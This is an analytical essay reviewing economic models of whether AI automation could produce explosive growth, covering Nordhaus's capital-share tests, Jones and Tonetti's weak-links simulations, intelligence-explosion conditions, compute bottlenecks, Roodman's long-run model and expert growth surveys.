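Albrecht is right that a σ above one isn't sufficient. When σ is 1.25 and capital starts with 40% of income, accumulating machines of constant quality can push their return down towards a floor of 2.6% of its starting level. If the return started at exactly the required 33%, accumulation would stop at once. But he treats continuing progress mainly as a cost, because it makes machines obsolete, and as a source of easier substitution. In Nordhaus's model, progress also raises the floor under the return. If machines improve 10% a year, the floor passes 33% after about 38 years, while the required return stays the same. Albrecht's argument is therefore strong against a single burst of automation but weak against machines that keep improving, unless land or some other fixed resource limits growth.

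The machines must also be paid for, and Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that part of the money comes from workers' savings, which automation can reduce. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines can finance further automation. Suppose that owners save 20% of their income and that continued automation requires investment equal to 10% of output. When labour earns 60% of income, owners save only 8% of output, so automation still depends on workers' savings. When labour's share falls to 50%, owners save the full 10%. A shift of income towards owners can therefore sustain automation even if the latest step slightly reduces output. Nordhaus assumes a constant saving rate, so his model leaves out this financing condition, which even an economy with a σ above one would have to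 meet.

Evidence from places where AI already does most of the work would do more to settle the argument than another estimate of σ for all capital, because in several of these models σ changes only when automation is nearly complete. If weak links persist in those places, firms should spend a growing share of their costs on the work that AI cannot do, and pay for that work should rise. Both should fall if no weak links remain. Customers' choices would also matter, especially whether they keep paying for a human teacher or doctor when a machine offers much the same service at a fraction of the price. Stevens found that freelance spending fell, which looks like replacement with no weak link remaining, but his data leave out engineers' pay, which could hide a new one.

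## How fast can growth rise when tasks are hard to substitute?

Economists who doubt that AI could cause explosive growth often point to bottlenecks, but few of them used to calculate how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made this complaint about appeals to physical limits and to inputs that nobody can accumulate. Several newer models include such calculations, and the results from those that allow for bottlenecks range from growth of about 2.5% a year half a century from now to a singularity within six years.

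### Unlimited output in some tasks

Jones and Tonetti begin with a calculation in which technology stands still except in one respect: machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks. The ceiling formula from Nordhaus's model then applies, with the task elasticity ε in place of σ and the income share of all the other tasks in place of labour's share:

output / starting output = (1 / share of the other tasks)^(ε/(1 − ε))

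Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, makes up about a third if it earns half of all labour income.

| Tasks with unlimited output | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive tasks | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti give the 19% figure as 18%. Either way, the gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy is small, and this follows directly from the low ε.

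However, the calculation assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double, and the gain would be 48% at ε = 0.3. The calculation also omits the effect on research. Scientists and engineers do cognitive work, so automating all cognitive work would speed up the discovery of new technology, which a static formula can't include.

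### Two calibrations and three endings

Jones and Tonetti's full model adds research funded by a fixed share of output, so automating production also automates the search for ideas. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. But ideas become harder to find, so a lasting 1% rise in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only a third of a percent. They set ε to 0.3, as in their historical estimates.

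The model has two calibrations. In the first, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

Each calibration has three possible long-run outcomes. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, 3% of tasks always need people. In the baseline, which lies between these two, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

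If AI continues past patterns, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, according to the paper's introduction, though the income gains in the same simulation suggest it reaches 2.5% nearer 2060. In 2060, income is just 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. The simulation's three long-run outcomes are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task. If some tasks are permanently out of their reach, growth instead falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

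In the computer calibration, growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts with 4.2% growth in 2020 and would have passed 5% by now, but American private business output has grown only 2.7% a year since 2019. This fast case is therefore better read as a path of about 40 years that the economy has not yet started than as a forecast for those dates.

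The numbers have changed with each version. Jones and Tonetti published an earlier draft in January 2026, and Jones presented newer simulations in May, renaming the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| Version | Income above trend in 2040, past patterns | Same, in 2060 | Growth in 2030, fast case | Growth in 2040, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | not included | not included |
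| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) discusses a version of the paper with the 13% figure and gives its elasticity as 0.2. If that is right, the fast case became faster even though tasks became harder to substitute, so a change in some other setting must have more than offset the lower elasticity.

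### Accelerating growth with a flat capital share

In the baseline, capital's share of income stays close to 37% while growth accelerates. A sign test that looks for a rising capital share, which Nordhaus considered the cleaner diagnostic, would therefore miss the acceleration.

In any task model with ε below one, better machines lower capital's share of income and further automation raises it. In the example by Aghion and colleagues, these effects cancelled only if automation happened to proceed at exactly the right pace. Here firms set the pace by automating more tasks as machines get cheaper relative to workers, which almost exactly offsets the fall in capital's share.

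With a constant capital share, and leaving aside productivity growth from other sources, the model gives:

growth of output per worker = improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − ε)

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At ε = 0.3, each percentage point of automation adds 1.43 percentage points to growth. Growth of 20% a year would require machines to take over nearly 14% of the remaining tasks every year, halving the human share of tasks about every five years. Labour could still earn more than 60% of income throughout, because people would be concentrated on ever fewer tasks that everything else depended on.

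The baseline version of the computer calibration is an extreme case in which income becomes infinite while labour keeps its share. The economy would therefore fail Nordhaus's capital-share test right up to the point where income becomes infinite.

The productivity test would not help much in the slow calibration, because growth rises by less than half a percentage point in the first 30 years. On the assumptions used earlier for Nordhaus's model, a straight line fitted to those years would slope downward about a third of the time.

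The flat capital share comes from a convenient formula for how quickly tasks become unsuitable for machines, and the baseline is exactly on the border between the other two endings. But under the slow calibration, the share also stays fairly flat for decades in those endings. More generally, then, when ε is below one, a flat capital share is poor evidence that growth won't accelerate.

### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

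The automation rate matters more than any other number in the model, and no statistical agency records it. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could do in each sector, and to estimate how far each was automated at various dates. They then averaged the estimates, giving every task equal weight. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, or about 1.7% a year.

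The January draft called this measure the key "weak link" in the results. One problem is that the lists cover only tasks that existed in the 1950s. Leaving out the good deal of new work people have taken up since then probably makes the economy look more automated than it is. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way to do an old task. They also need to assume that firms first automate tasks at which people are relatively unproductive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines.

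As a check, Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's automation rates. The estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business then drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which nearly eliminates their main historical finding.

The forecasts are just as sensitive. Jones and Tonetti express the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back to output as a single number, Φ. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at:

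long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

An approximation connects Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − ε)) / growth of output

With automation at 1.7% a year and output growing 3%, Φ is very close to one. Halving the automation rate would lower Φ to 0.57, and doubling it would raise Φ to 1.8. In the computer calibration, with automation at about 4%, Φ is 2.06.

For the slow calibration, Jones and Tonetti's exact formula gives a Φ of 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long transition. The 0.95 appears to rest on an error. They use a long-run capital share of 36%, but the parameters they list imply 41%, which raises Φ to about 1.13, so the slow calibration would also end in an explosion. This hardly changes the outlook for the next few decades, since the economy moves so slowly towards either outcome. But it means the 2.5% growth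 path shouldn't be read as a prediction that growth will stay modest.

### A singularity within six years

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

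In the model, the economy is a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Growth explodes if two feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector speed up research in another, whose advances then speed up research in the first. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

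In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on this framework and explain how to add up the loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates without further inputs if the loops' strengths add up to more than one.

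An example with invented numbers shows how feedback loops add up. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI raises the pace of new discoveries by 0.9%. That loop has a strength of 0.72. Suppose also that past discoveries directly help with new ones, with a strength of 0.2. The total is 0.92, which is below the threshold of 1, so progress slows down. If higher output also pays for extra research, adding a third loop of 0.1, the total rises to 1.02 and progress accelerates. No single loop reaches the threshold, which may be why a little automation outside software matters in the six-year simulation.

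This is consistent with the finding that infinite software would make the economy 2% richer. That calculation holds all other technology fixed, whereas here software research speeds up research elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and work out what follows, without forecasting that it will happen.

As for bottlenecks, they find that these "do not overturn the result if task automation advances sufficiently fast". How fast is that?

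### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses a model of AI research to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computer chips.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test of whether returns to research are strong enough for an explosion once AI does the research. Under this test, they are strong enough if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. Tadepalli objects that the test treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

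He therefore uses a task model in which research tasks are complements, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve, and the slower one limits its speed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread too thinly across more tasks.

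Tadepalli measures each as a return: the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Both returns must exceed one.

| | Point estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw every input from its range of uncertainty. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of the draws, and its rate of progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

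The task elasticity, ε, enters only the capability return, which is proportional to 1/(1 − ε). Tadepalli sets ε at 0.61. Lowering it to 0.3, with everything else unchanged, would cut the point estimate from 3.45 to 1.92. Even at ε = 0, where research tasks could not replace one another at all, the estimate would be 1.35, still above one. This is because the limit human researchers place on total research rises as their share of tasks shrinks, though more slowly when the elasticity is low. A 1% fall in that share raises the limit by 2.6% at ε = 0.61 and by 1% at ε = 0.

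This is the clearest case in the literature of an explosion that a low elasticity between tasks does not prevent, but the interval for the capability return is very wide. Tadepalli derives the return from METR's time horizons (the lengths of task that AI models complete half the time) and an assumption about how long research tasks take people. He also assumes that the human share keeps shrinking at a constant rate relative to AI progress. If AI never learned to do the last 3% of research tasks, the capability condition would eventually fail.

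### Computing power and researchers

Besides running automated researchers, AI companies need computing power to train models and to test ideas in experiments. Tadepalli leaves out both of these other uses. If experiments are essential, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

Whether they would depends on another elasticity of substitution, between computing power and researchers' thinking. If it is above one, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for example through better-chosen experiments. If it is below one, the fixed stock of chips limits research output, and the ceiling formula applies again. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power accounts for half the cost of research. Unlimited thinking would then leave research output unchanged if the elasticity were zero, and would multiply it by about 1.35 if the elasticity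 were 0.3, by almost 3 if it were 0.6, and by about 500 if it were 0.9.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, with opposite results in its two models. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a lack of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. The other model accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest current AI models, and its estimated elasticity is about zero.

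The two results reflect different views of how large an experiment must be to be informative. If small experiments are enough, a fixed stock of chips can run plenty of them, but if tests must be near full scale, the same chips can run fewer each time the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they hope to run randomised trials. For now I see no good statistical reason to prefer either result.

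Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose by estimating how much AI speeds up research given today's bottlenecks. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Speed-ups reported by AI engineers suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback from better AI to faster AI research is therefore too weak at present to sustain acceleration, though it has been strengthening. Self-reported speed-ups are weak evidence, so the 9% estimate could easily be inaccurate.

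If computing power turns out to be the bottleneck, an explosion could still happen, but not through software alone. It would depend more on the economic loop, in which AI revenue pays for more chips. That loop requires factories and power stations, which take time to build.

### How fast is AI research being automated?

METR's time horizons can be used as a rough check on the assumed automation rates. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months, according to the figures Tadepalli uses. If AI can do the research tasks shorter than its horizon, people are left with the longer ones, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks with every doubling.

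How much the human share of tasks shrinks depends on how many very long tasks research contains. Suppose each doubling of the horizon removes 10% of the tasks that people still do. The human share then falls by 17% a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by 27% a year if it doubles every four.

| | Yearly fall in the human share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 (ChatGPT's estimate) | 1.7% |
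| Computer industry, 1987–2017 (ChatGPT's estimate) | about 4% |
| AI research, if each doubling of the horizon removes 10% of human tasks | 17% to 27% |

The 10% is invented, but the true figure would have to be much lower to change the conclusion. The human share would fall by only 4% a year, as in the computer industry, if each doubling removed just 1% to 2% of the remaining human tasks. However, the horizon is a generous measure, because it counts a task as within reach when AI completes it half the time, and length is not the only thing that makes research hard.

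Direct figures from AI companies would be a better guide. Tadepalli points out that each developer reports different statistics on how much AI speeds up its research, and that nobody knows whether these are the right ones for forecasting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, among other things, the share of technical advances that AI produces. When tasks are complementary, a breakdown by type of work would be even more useful, because researchers will spend more and more of their time on the work that AI does badly.

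### Why the models disagree

A low task elasticity explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. We can put Jones and Tonetti's settings roughly on Tadepalli's scale by subtracting from Φ the small part that comes from people getting better at their work. The remainder is the growth in output that automation makes possible for each 1% of growth in research spending.

| Model | ε | Capability return |
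|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | 3.45 |
| Tadepalli, with ε lowered | 0.3 | 1.9 |

With the same ε, AI research looks almost exactly like Jones and Tonetti's computer industry. It differs from their slow calibration in how quickly machines take over tasks. Even if two people both accept an elasticity of 0.3, one who expects AI to spread through the economy as earlier machines did gets 0.8, while one who expects it to spread as computers did within the computer industry gets 1.9.

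The starting speed accounts for much of the difference in dates. As a rough guide, Jones and Tonetti give the time until an explosion as:

years = 1 / [(Φ − 1) × starting growth rate]

For the computer calibration this gives 23 years. Their full simulation takes about 40, because weak links slow growth. AI software starts out improving much faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A process that starts at that pace can explode within a few years, while one that starts at 4% a year needs decades, even if the feedback is equally strong.

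The models also differ in how much of the economy has to change. Tadepalli models an explosion within AI research and makes no claim about GDP. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could rapidly improve at "narrow" skills, such as optimising its own code, without getting much better at the broader skills the rest of the economy needs. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one, whereas fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of automating research, since their simulation requires only 5% automation in the rest of the economy.

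For GDP, much depends on physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably keep doing for at least several decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering and training data. On that view, growth exceeds 30% a year by 2040, and the remaining weak links are things like energy, so the elasticity between human tasks and machine tasks no longer matters. The post offers little evidence on how quickly factories could build such robots or on their cost, which matters because a robot that can rewire a house must also do it for less than an electrician charges.

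## What does a growth projection for the next century depend on?

Nordhaus's conclusion that a singularity is at least a century away rests on a linear extrapolation of capital's share of income. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time that share reaches 80%. He found that capital's share in the whole American economy had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, it would take 85 years to rise from about 40% to 80%, which gives his date of 2100. He called the projection "a primitive exercise" and allowed 20 years either way, depending on which years are used to estimate the trend.

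The 2015 paper gives the date as 2100 in its text but as 100 years away, or about 2115, in its summary table. Nordhaus repeated both figures in a revised draft of January 2017. Nordhaus's 2021 article still concludes that the singularity is not near.

Nordhaus's 20-year margin is much too narrow. Since 1990 capital's share has risen by only 0.19 points a year in the whole economy and 0.21 in nonfarm business, so reaching 80% at those rates would take about 200 years. He also based the faster trend on just 13 years of data and extended it over the next 85.

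The delay could be even longer. Each regression also estimates a slope for the years before the break in trend. If the later coefficient measures the change in slope, as is usual, the share in the whole economy has risen by 0.45 points a year since 2000 and 0.16 since 1990. In nonfarm business, it has risen by 0.32 and 0.06 points a year over the same periods. At these rates, the share would take from 89 years to more than 650 to reach 80%.

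Newer data hardly change the faster projection. Capital's share in nonfarm business is now 47.3% and has risen by 0.42 percentage points a year since early 2000. Extending that trend gives a date of about 2105.

A bigger problem is that the 80% threshold applies to a different series from the one Nordhaus extended. In the simulation, capital means information capital, while Nordhaus extended a share that includes income from houses, factories and oil wells. Information capital starts from a much lower share, so it has further to rise to reach 80%, and the projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

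### Replacing the straight line

The model's own law for the share makes a straight line unnecessary. Since the log of the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises each year by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ times the growth of effective capital per worker, the time to reach a given share is:

years = log(final ratio / starting ratio) / (ρ × growth of effective capital per worker)

If the share rises from 35% to 80%, the ratio rises from 0.54 to 4, a factor of 7.4. The table shows how many years that takes.

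| σ | Effective capital per worker grows 5% a year | 13% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 842 | 324 | 168 |
| 1.1 | 441 | 170 | 88 |
| 1.25 | 201 | 77 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 46 | 24 |
| 2 | 80 | 31 | 16 |

At 13% growth, the share takes 170 years to reach that level if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1.1, and 46 years if it is 1.5. That gap of more than a century comes from a difference in σ that economists would struggle to detect in the data. If σ is one or below, the share never reaches that level.

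Faster capital growth shortens the wait in every row because the share depends only on how far effective capital has outgrown labour, so doubling the pace halves the wait. In the full model, the pace also rises over time because a richer economy builds more machines. Effective capital grows 25% a year by the time the share reaches 80%, so if it starts at 13%, the wait at σ = 1.25 is between 40 and 77 years. Nordhaus noted in the 2017 draft that slower capital growth lengthens the time to the singularity "greatly".

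The same draft contains his own estimates of σ for American business from 1965 to 2014. When he assumed that technical change had favoured neither labour nor capital, he estimated σ at 1.19 (standard error 0.04). If effective capital per worker grows 13% a year, that implies 97 years, with a range of 72 to 160 years for values of σ within two standard errors. When he allowed a steady bias in technical change, he estimated σ at 0.83, which implies no date, so the projection depends more on the assumption about bias than on sampling error.

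The draft's estimates for information capital alone are more favourable to accelerating growth. Nordhaus compared changes in each asset's share of the capital stock with changes in its relative price, and calculated an elasticity of 1.57 for information-processing equipment over 1929–2015. For 2000–2015, however, the estimate is 0.71 for that equipment and 1.25 for software. The method attributes the whole change in an asset's share to its price, so new uses for computers would also raise the estimate.

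### When the shape of the curve matters

For capital as a whole, projecting the share with the model's S-shaped curve instead of a straight line makes little difference. If the share is 40% and rises 0.47 points a year while effective capital per worker grows 13% a year, σ is about 1.18. The share then reaches 80% in 92 years on the curve, compared with 85 on the straight line. The two results are close because the curve is steepest at 50% and fairly straight on either side.

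At low shares the curve bends much more. Nordhaus made a second projection, for information capital's share of the capital stock. If information capital means information-processing equipment plus intellectual property, his figures put that share at 4.6% in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. There are at least three reasonable ways to extend the trend between those dates to 80%:

| What stays constant after 2012 | Years to reach 80% |
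|---|---|
| Percentage points gained each year | 661 |
| Growth of the log ratio of information capital to other capital | 220 |
| Percentage growth of the share | 137 |

All three fit the two data points exactly. The straight line does not account for a growing share rising faster over time. Under constant percentage growth, the share would pass its limit of 100% only 15 years after reaching 80%. The middle row has the same form as the model's law and is the most defensible. Nordhaus extended the growth rate of 1960–2012 and concluded that the share would not reach 80% within a century, which is true in every row.

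The result also depends on the period chosen. From 1990 to 2012, the share rose only from 9.1% to 10.1%. At that percentage growth rate, the rise would take more than 400 years.

### Forecasts from past growth rates

Nordhaus has also forecast growth over the rest of the century by more conventional methods, and the result is far from a singularity. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares an expert survey with a statistical model. Its main estimate is that world income per person will grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

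If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 90% chance that average annual growth will be between 0.3% and 3.9%. After 90 years, the world would be 1.3 times as rich as in 2010 at the low end and 31 times as rich at the high end. That range is wide enough to matter for climate policy, but growth of 20% a year would be 16 standard deviations above its midpoint. He extended the capital share to 2100 to see how far off a singularity would be if one were coming, not to predict what would happen by then.

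In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) applied a purely statistical method to income per person in 113 countries, using data from 1900 to 2017. They first removed movements shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, by fitting each country's data with a constant, a straight trend and 15 slow waves. This reduces a complete 118-year record to 17 numbers, which is roughly how much information a century of data contains about one country's long-run growth.

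The model splits each country's income into a global trend and the country's distance from that trend. The global trend can speed up or slow down for decades at a time. Countries drift back towards it very slowly, and most take between 78 and 502 years to close half of the gap. Simulating the model a century forward gives a very wide range of possible incomes for every country, even with so many countries in the data.

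But while growth can drift upwards in this method, it is no more likely to do so when the economy is larger. The method therefore leaves out Nordhaus's mechanism, so a low probability of explosive growth in such a forecast is not evidence against that mechanism.

Some users of the forecasts also trim the extremes. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a study of long-run climate damage, censored the tails of Müller, Stock and Watson's distribution, which become very wide over 100 to 300 years, according to its appendix. Censoring is sensible if the extremes are artefacts of the method, but it also removes the outcomes in which growth differs most from past experience.

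Long-range forecasts are hard to check, but there is some evidence about ten-year ones. Morikawa (2020), in *Most long term growth forecasts by economics researchers biased upwards*, compared forecasts for Japan from 2006 and 2007 with actual growth and found that most were too high. The global financial crisis followed almost immediately, so many of the errors probably had the same cause. The forecasts are therefore closer to one independent observation than to hundreds, and are weak evidence of a general bias towards optimism.

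### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The conclusion changes completely when the data go back to the start of farming. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, its core is:

growth rate of output = s × Y^B

A positive B means that a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. Output in the model therefore reaches infinity in finite time, with a median date of 2047.

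In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043, compared with about 3% or less in standard extrapolations.

Roodman calculates a probability of about 10^−69 that the explosion never happens. That figure assumes the equation is correct and will remain so, which means we can infer almost nothing from it about the actual probability. He thinks infinite output is impossible, but takes the prediction as a sign that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system may collapse if growth destroys something it needs.

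The date is also too early for the economy we actually have. Without shocks, the equation implies:

years until the explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

An explosion in 2047 would require world output to have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same B moves the explosion to about 2068, and starting from 3% moves it to about 2080. In an earlier abstract, Roodman (2020) acknowledged that the model poorly fits both the surge of the nineteenth century and the stable growth of recent decades.

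The commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?* suggested a delay of at least 20 to 40 years as a correction to this model. Roodman's equation treats shocks as independent from one moment to the next, but the commenter thought that slow periods persist and that their effect fades over a few doublings of output rather than a fixed number of years. Correcting for the current growth rate alone accounts for about 20 years of the delay. That correction assumes acceleration resumes at once, so any further persistence would add to the 20 years.

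Roodman's best defence is that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling labour, capital and knowledge together should more than double output. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate. He therefore thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries is what needs explaining. Growth can accelerate even with falling returns to research if the combined returns to all inputs are high enough.

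This is a good reason not to treat steady growth as a law of nature. But 200 years of steady growth in the leading economies is evidence about how they work now, whether or not economists have a satisfying explanation for it.

A projection also depends on the choice of equation. Roodman describes a 1988 model by Ronald Lee that combines population, technology and natural resources. It can also produce ever faster growth, but output stays finite at every date. Hanson, whose objection to Nordhaus's singularity model prompted much of this discussion, used a third form in 2000. He treated history as a series of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. By his extrapolation, the next mode would double the world economy in a matter of days. So his objection does not come from a general belief that growth must stay slow.

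### Whether growth depends on people

An earlier forecast of the same kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted Roodman's core equation to 2,000 years of world population. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth had slowed to about 1% a year by the time Roodman wrote.

The reason for that failure also affects forecasts of output. As people became richer, they had fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, a plain-language account of Roodman's work, describes this as a reversal of the earlier pattern. In the Forum discussion of it, one commenter saw no great mystery in the long acceleration, since innovation is an important part of growth and more people produce more of it. If that is the mechanism, a projection fitted to past data assumes a link between wealth and population growth that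 no longer holds.

In Charles Jones's model, steady growth needs ever more researchers, and in the long run their number cannot grow faster than the population. By Jones and Tonetti's figure, 1% more research produces a third of a percent more ideas, so population growth of 1% a year sustains growth in ideas of about 0.33% a year. Population growth of 0.7%, the rate for 2100 in the United Nations' high projection, would sustain 0.23%, and a constant population would sustain none.

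Roodman calls Jones's theory sensible but notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. The theory can accommodate this because research employment grew much faster than population after 1950 and because Americans also use ideas from abroad. But the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever, so without some replacement for human researchers, the theory points to slower rather than steady growth.

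AI could replace human researchers. The research workforce would then grow with investment in chips instead of with births, and the same theory would predict acceleration if the feedback were strong enough. A projection that includes only human researchers and one that also includes machines can use the same facts about the past two centuries and still differ greatly after 2050.

### What economists expect from AI

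People can forecast the effects of such a change in a survey even if it has no historical precedent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast American GDP growth unconditionally, and again on the assumption of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, costs no more and is equally reliable.

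| Median forecast of annual growth, 2045–2049 | No condition | Rapid AI progress | Median 10th to 90th percentile under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

AI experts here are people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%. If they became certain of it, their median growth forecast would rise by only one percentage point, so the low probability is not the main reason for their low forecasts. The extra growth would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast.

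To explain their answers, the economists most often pointed to how slowly earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In task-model terms, they expect weak links to hold back output for decades after machines can do most of the work. Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about long-run growth comes mainly from different views of how capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of when it will arrive. News of better AI systems might therefore change these forecasts less than one would expect.

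The 69 economists in the final sample are a small and unusual group. The survey took about eight hours, most of the people invited did not complete it, and those who did were younger and more often European than the rest. Weighting the answers by experience and location made little difference to the results for growth, but it could not correct for differences in opinion between economists who volunteered and those who didn't.

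The survey's summary also leaves out part of the upper tail. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year when they combined the forecasts, to limit the influence of outliers. The AI experts' combined distribution reached that cap at its 90th percentile, and some individual forecasts were well above it. The cap matters here because it is below Nordhaus's threshold, though it would be harmless for most economic questions.

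Published projections differ even more than the survey groups do. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI will make GDP 3.7% larger by 2075, which is less than 0.04 percentage points of extra growth a year. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. This second estimate is conditional on a much larger change in technology than the gradual adoption considered in the first.

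### Which choices matter most

The trend window and the shape of the curve can each change Nordhaus's date by a factor of two to five, but only if σ is above one. The value of σ matters more, because a small drop from above one to below it leaves the model with no date. How much σ matters depends on whether the production function stays fixed, since automation could remove the limit that labour sets on growth even if σ was below one beforehand. The historical projections depend similarly on whether machines can add to the research workforce. Neither question can be answered from the last century's growth record, so a projection depends most on whether the forecaster allows for a break with that record.

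How much a possible break in the growth trend changes a projection depends on whether one wants the median or the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that income per person grows 2.1% a year until 2100, and a 10% chance that growth jumps to 20% in 2050 and stays there. Income in 2100 is 4.7 times today's in the first case and about 15,000 times today's in the second, if no physical limit intervenes. The median is 4.7 times today's income, but the average is about 1,500 times. If the chance of a break is only 1%, the average is still about 155 times today's income.

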